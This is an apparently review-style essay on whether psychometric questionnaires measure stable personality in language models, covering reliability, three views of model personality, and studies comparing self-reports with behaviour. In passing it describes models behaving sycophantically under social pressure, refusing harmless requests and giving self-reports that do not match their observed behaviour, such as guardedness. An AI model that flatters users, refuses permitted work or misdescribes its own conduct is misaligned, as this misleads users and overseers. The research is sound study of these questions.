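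Other evidence on prompts is mixed. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested 17 models for sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability across reworded items and prompts. Ma and colleagues found that whether Qwen or Llama scored higher on extraversion depended on how they measured it. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not varied the instructions, option symbols, items and persona together while keeping their meaning the same. Without doing this, researchers cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the prompt and how much from the models.

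A stricter test would use balanced scales to estimate t separately for each prompt, then check whether the models keep their order. Meyer and colleagues showed that bias dominated under all ten of their conditions, but that doesn't show whether the models kept their order. Their cleaned data are public, so others could compare the order of the open models across those conditions without rerunning them. They also suggest balancing an existing questionnaire by reversing the answer scale for half of the items without changing their wording. This would take little work, but nobody has tested it yet.

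## Whether stable scores show stable traits

If a model gets the same extraversion score under every seed, item order and paraphrase, the score is reliable, but it measures extraversion only if something in the model both makes it act in an extraverted way and produces those answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* takes this requirement from a causal theory of validity, in which the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must change the score. Reliability statistics can't establish either condition. A model might answer the BFI consistently because its training data contained the items word for word.

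Researchers also disagree about what kind of attribute to look for.

### Three views of a model's personality

According to the trait view, some models have a personality that questionnaires can measure. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families. They concluded that some models' scores are reliable and valid under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger and instruction-tuned models. They call the personality "synthetic", and their claim is about what the models write. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

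Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that a model is a superposition of perspectives and is not like an individual. The metaphor comes from quantum physics, where a particle is in a superposition of several states until a measurement produces one of them. Many people and communities wrote the texts a model learns from, and on this view each prompt brings out one of their perspectives. A perspective can be a character or something less personal, such as the viewpoint of a log file or of code with thousands of contributors.

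In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people's broad traits predict their specific behaviour poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites him for the finding that the correlation between a trait and a single behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that much of a person's consistency lies in if-then patterns, such as being reliably talkative with friends and quiet with superiors.

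William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a density distribution, meaning the whole range of ways a person acts and how often each occurs. His participants reported their current behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks. Each person's behaviour varied widely, but people's averages ranked in nearly the same order from one part of the period to another. On this view, a description of someone's personality has to include the variation in their behaviour.

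Two hypothetical models would differ in this sense if model A's extraversion averaged 3.8 across everyday contexts and model B's averaged 3.2. Suppose both models' scores are normally distributed with an SD of 0.6. If each model is observed in one random context, B scores higher 24% of the time. When each model's scores are averaged over 20 random contexts, B scores higher in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

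The three views predict different results when the context changes. If the trait view is right, models should roughly keep their scores and rank order. If Kovač and colleagues are right, context should affect scores more than the choice of model does. The distribution view allows single scores to vary widely, as long as repeated measurements give the same averages over many contexts or the same if-then patterns.

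The distribution view is harder to apply to a language model than to a person. A person's distribution comes from the situations in their daily life, but a model has no typical set of situations. The same weights can run a coding assistant and a companion app, and would probably have a different average in each. Researchers therefore have to specify the range of contexts before they can interpret a model's average.

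### What 1,250 simulated respondents can show

Cronbach's alpha requires respondents who differ, and a single model is one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues solved this by giving each model 50 short biographies to act out. They combined these with five introductory phrases and five versions of the answer scale to produce 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They presented each item in a separate prompt and recorded the model's most probable option as its answer.

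The biographies come from a collection of dialogues. Most list hobbies, jobs and favourite foods, but some describe personality directly. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, another is noticeably organised, and a third has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out.

Alpha on the 300-item IPIP-NEO was between 0.95 and 0.98 for every trait in Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model of known size, and between 0.95 and 0.97 in GPT-4o. It was near zero or negative in the Llama 2 models without instruction tuning. IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.90 in both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o.

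Response bias is unlikely to explain such high alphas on a questionnaire as balanced as the IPIP-NEO. The larger models evidently answered as a shy or organised person would across many differently worded items. Some of the lower alphas are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. Llama 2-Chat 7B's alpha of 0.76 for openness counts as acceptable, but with 60 items it corresponds to an average correlation between items of only 0.05.

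These figures don't measure the stability of the model's own personality. A simulated respondent's trait score can be written as:

score = model's own level + effect of the biography + effect of the wording

Alpha and correlations depend only on differences between respondents, so they do not reflect the model's own trait level, which is the same for all 1,250. If a model's personality were so rigid that it ignored the biographies and the wording, its scores would not vary between respondents and alpha would be undefined. This happened on a small scale with one of the PaLM models, which gave identical answers to two items in all 1,250 cases. The researchers had to remove those items before calculating reliability.

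The respondents are also not independent, because each biography appears 25 times. If biographies accounted for 80% of the variance in a trait score, the 1,250 respondents would provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. A correlation of 0.90 would still be convincing with 62 respondents, but the published significance levels assume 1,250 independent ones. Serapio-García and colleagues say that repeating the biographies makes their data unsuitable for a conventional factor analysis.

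Serapio-García and colleagues established that larger instruction-tuned models portray a described person consistently. Their results fit with those of Meyer and colleagues, who found mostly response bias when models took the same questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, without personas. The questionnaire can distinguish between the characters a model plays even if it barely distinguishes between the models.

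They also checked whether the scores matched behaviour. Four models wrote social media posts in response to 2,250 prompts that specified a trait level using a list of adjectives and qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". A program then estimated the writer's personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

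However, the same prompt controlled both the questionnaire answers and the posts. The trait level in the prompt correlated with the personality in the posts at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model, and with the questionnaire scores at 0.80 or more in eleven of the twelve models tested. If the prompt were the only link, the correlation between posts and scores would be roughly the product of these two correlations, between 0.54 and 0.82. The observed correlation of 0.67 is well within that range, though this is only a rough check because the figures cover somewhat different sets of prompts. The posts show that a model follows an instruction about personality in two kinds of text, but not how it behaves without such an instruction.

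### How unrelated context changes the answers

Kovač and colleagues tested their view on a ChatGPT model from March 2023. They asked each question after a conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke, or after a Wikipedia paragraph on a type of music. In another experiment, they rewrote the question as a chat message, a configuration file, LaTeX or program code. They ran each context 50 times with the answer options in different orders. They always took the model's most probable answer and left its earlier answers out of the prompt.

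The main results concern values, not personality traits. Conversation topic and text format each significantly changed all ten personal values and all six cultural values. For example, the model scored higher on indulgence after the conversation about a joke than after the one about grammar, and lower on benevolence when the question was in C++ code than when it was in a chat. The music paragraphs changed nine of the ten personal values and four of the six cultural values.

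With 50 runs per context, a significance test can detect even small shifts, so Kovač and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's changes with those found in studies of people. They report that ChatGPT's were often much larger than the changes people show over eight years of early adulthood. One of their measures is based on how each respondent's values rank against one another, and a general preference for high numbers would not alter that ranking. However, the model is old, and greedy decoding may have exaggerated the shifts.

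These shifts are evidence against a fixed set of values in this model. They are weaker evidence for the superposition, because a single, easily distracted respondent would also give different answers in different contexts. Kovač and colleagues recommend describing how a model's values change from one context to the next, which is close to the distribution view.

They also measured how well 16 models take on a perspective when told to. To calculate a controllability score, they put all trait or value scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average untargeted score from the average targeted score. On the Big Five, a later GPT-3.5 model scored highest, at 0.40, while OpenAI's older Curie, Babbage and Ada models scored about zero.

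Serapio-García and colleagues also found that prompts can change a model's scores. When they asked Flan-PaLM 540B for the lowest and then the highest level of a trait, the median score moved by an average of 3.67 of the 4 possible points. They regard this as further evidence that the test is valid, because the scores respond to the trait in the prompt, while Kovač and colleagues regard such flexibility as a reason not to think of a model as an individual. Both conclusions are reasonable, since the first is about the questionnaire and the second is about the model. But if an instruction can move a score across almost the whole scale, the score describes the model together with its prompt.

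### From unstable answers to "architectural foundations"

Tosato and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores were unstable and inferred that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. This inference assumes that the models' behaviour is as unstable as their answers and that their architecture is the cause, but the experiments tested neither assumption.

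Self-reports (a model's answers about itself) may not capture what models do. However, several studies have found that the two were related, including one on models' awareness of behaviours they had learned in fine-tuning. The link may therefore exist for some behaviours, but researchers have to test each one.

The claim about architecture has less support. In the same study, the Buddhist monk persona made answers steadier, which is some evidence against the claim because a prompt does not change the architecture. Tosato and colleagues also suggest that the instability comes from training on diverse internet texts, and cite Kovač and colleagues in support. If so, different training might reduce it.

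In people, unstable answers don't imply unstable behaviour. Someone who hesitates between 3 and 4 on "is talkative" may give a different answer each time even though how much they talk barely changes. Another person may always answer 5 to "is a reliable worker" but regularly miss deadlines. To tell such cases apart in a language model, researchers have to measure the stability of its answers and its behaviour separately.

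### Self-reports and behaviour in 11 models

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026) did this for four kinds of behaviour. The models played a card game that measures risk-taking, faced pressure to agree with others (sycophancy), stated and revised their confidence in answers (honesty), and took an association test for implicit bias. Each of the 11 models also answered questions about its attitudes and intentions for each task. These questions were based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which deals with one specific action instead of a person's general character.

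The researchers placed the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. They varied the temperature, seed and system prompt, and used two opposed versions of the questions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. This gave 54 settings per model. All the correlations below are across the settings of one model, averaged over the models:

| Behaviour | Self-reports, one conversation against two | Behaviour, one conversation against two | Self-report with behaviour, one conversation | Self-report with behaviour, two conversations |
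|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The models' self-reports of sycophancy were fairly stable whether or not the questions came just before the task, but their behaviour differed between the two arrangements. The researchers think that a model asked to evaluate a way of acting tends to adopt it. The link between what it said and what it did then disappears when the earlier answers are no longer in the context.

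Implicit bias showed the opposite pattern, with behaviour almost perfectly reproducible and self-reports much less so. A stronger stated intention to avoid bias also went with more stereotyped responses. Tosato and colleagues' inference therefore does not hold in general, because current models can behave very consistently in at least one respect while their answers about it vary.

For sycophancy, individual models differed widely from the average. In Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the correlation between behaviour in the two arrangements was about −0.9 or lower. If every model had equal weight in the average, the other eight averaged about +0.5. The questions therefore seem to have reversed some models' behaviour and left that of others moderately consistent. Because the questions came in two opposed versions, a difference between those versions could explain much of these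 extreme values.

Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models. A developer who gives a chatbot a persona may therefore get a steadier self-description without a matching change in what it does.

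Big Five scores predicted behaviour much less well than the specific questions did. Even within one conversation, the most predictive trait for each of the first three tasks correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the predicted direction.

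This is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it seems. The correlations come from differences between settings of the same model. In the same study, a model's openness scores under these settings were almost unrelated from one session to another, and variation that is mostly noise cannot predict anything. The specific questions had an advantage because their two opposed versions gave the answers a systematic source of variation. The study also doesn't test whether a model with a higher agreeableness score behaves more agreeably than other models.

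Many of the same researchers had already reported a gap between self-reports and behaviour in *The Personality Illusion* (Pengrui Han and others, 2025). According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, that paper found coherent personality profiles that did not predict the models' choices in behavioural tasks. The newer paper identifies two weaknesses in the earlier design. The questionnaires measured the Big Five, which predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, and they were given in separate sessions from the tasks, linked only by matching sampling settings. The newer results suggest that both weaknesses mattered, since specific questions did predict behaviour when they shared a conversation with the task. But for most models, the link between separate conversations stayed weak even with better questions.

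### Self-reports and behaviour across 25 models

Comparing different models avoids noisy variation within one model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026) did this with questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. If ordinary personality tests fail only because their items suit people better than models, this questionnaire should be more successful.

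Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times, with every item in a fresh conversation. A factor analysis of the 240 self-rating items produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in the other half of the runs, and each had an alpha of at least 0.93. Run-to-run correlations were also at least 0.965, so the scores are about as reliable as questionnaire scores can be.

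To measure behaviour, the study collected five replies from each model to each of 20 ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of these replies on the five factors. The correlations between the models' self-reports and these ratings were:

| Factor | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.47 |
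| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.31 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings lowers these correlations, because even a perfect self-report could correlate with the ratings only up to about the square root of their reliability. For verbosity this limit is 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 is fairly high. For guardedness the limit is 0.79, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. People could see stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' self-reports did not reflect them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report score for guardedness was far below average, while people rated it slightly above average.

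With only 25 models, the intervals for single factors are wide, so a moderate correlation for responsiveness or boldness is still possible. The low average correlation is better established, and it doesn't depend entirely on human judgment, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

Besides self-ratings, the questionnaire contained 60 scenario items, in which a model chose one of four responses to a situation. The models' ranking on the scenario items was unrelated to their ranking on self-ratings meant to measure the same characteristic (average correlation −0.07). This is another limit on the questionnaire's reliability, and repeating the questionnaire would not reveal it.

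Using language models as judges could also make self-reports seem more valid than they are. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models but at 0.18 with ratings from people. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) in one test, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

Self-reports may match some kinds of behaviour better than others. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes research in which a chatbot's personality scores were mostly weakly related to how users perceived it in task-based dialogue. But the scores matched the personality that researchers had assigned to the chatbot, and they were related, to varying degrees, to the personality that raters saw in its creative stories. This agrees with the strong results that Serapio-García and colleagues found for social media posts. When a prompt assigns a personality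 and the task leaves room to express it, scores and text tend to agree.

### Looking for traits inside the model

Researchers could also look for a trait in a model's activations, without asking the model about it. Tosato and colleagues describe work by Chen and others (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions in activations that correspond to characteristics such as sycophancy. These vectors can track changes in personality while a model is in use and predict unintended changes from training. Researchers can therefore use them to measure stability, but finding a vector doesn't show that a model's position along it stays the same across conversations.

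Ma and colleagues built a method on this idea, and its scores were steadier than questionnaire scores when they changed the questions about a trait. A test of the three views would have to keep the questions the same and change the surrounding context, for example by asking them after the conversations that Kovač and colleagues used. It would also have to check whether a model's position predicts its behavior.

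Existing data on behaviour could provide a first test of the distribution view. The reliability figures in the 25-model study come from splitting each model's human ratings at random, so both halves can include replies to the same requests. Splitting the 20 requests into two groups of ten would show whether models keep their ranking when the situation changes. The study has released its data, and its three language-model judges rated all 2,500 replies except those by models from their own companies. If the ranking held, that would be evidence of stable differences in behaviour over this range of requests, regardless of the models' self-reports.
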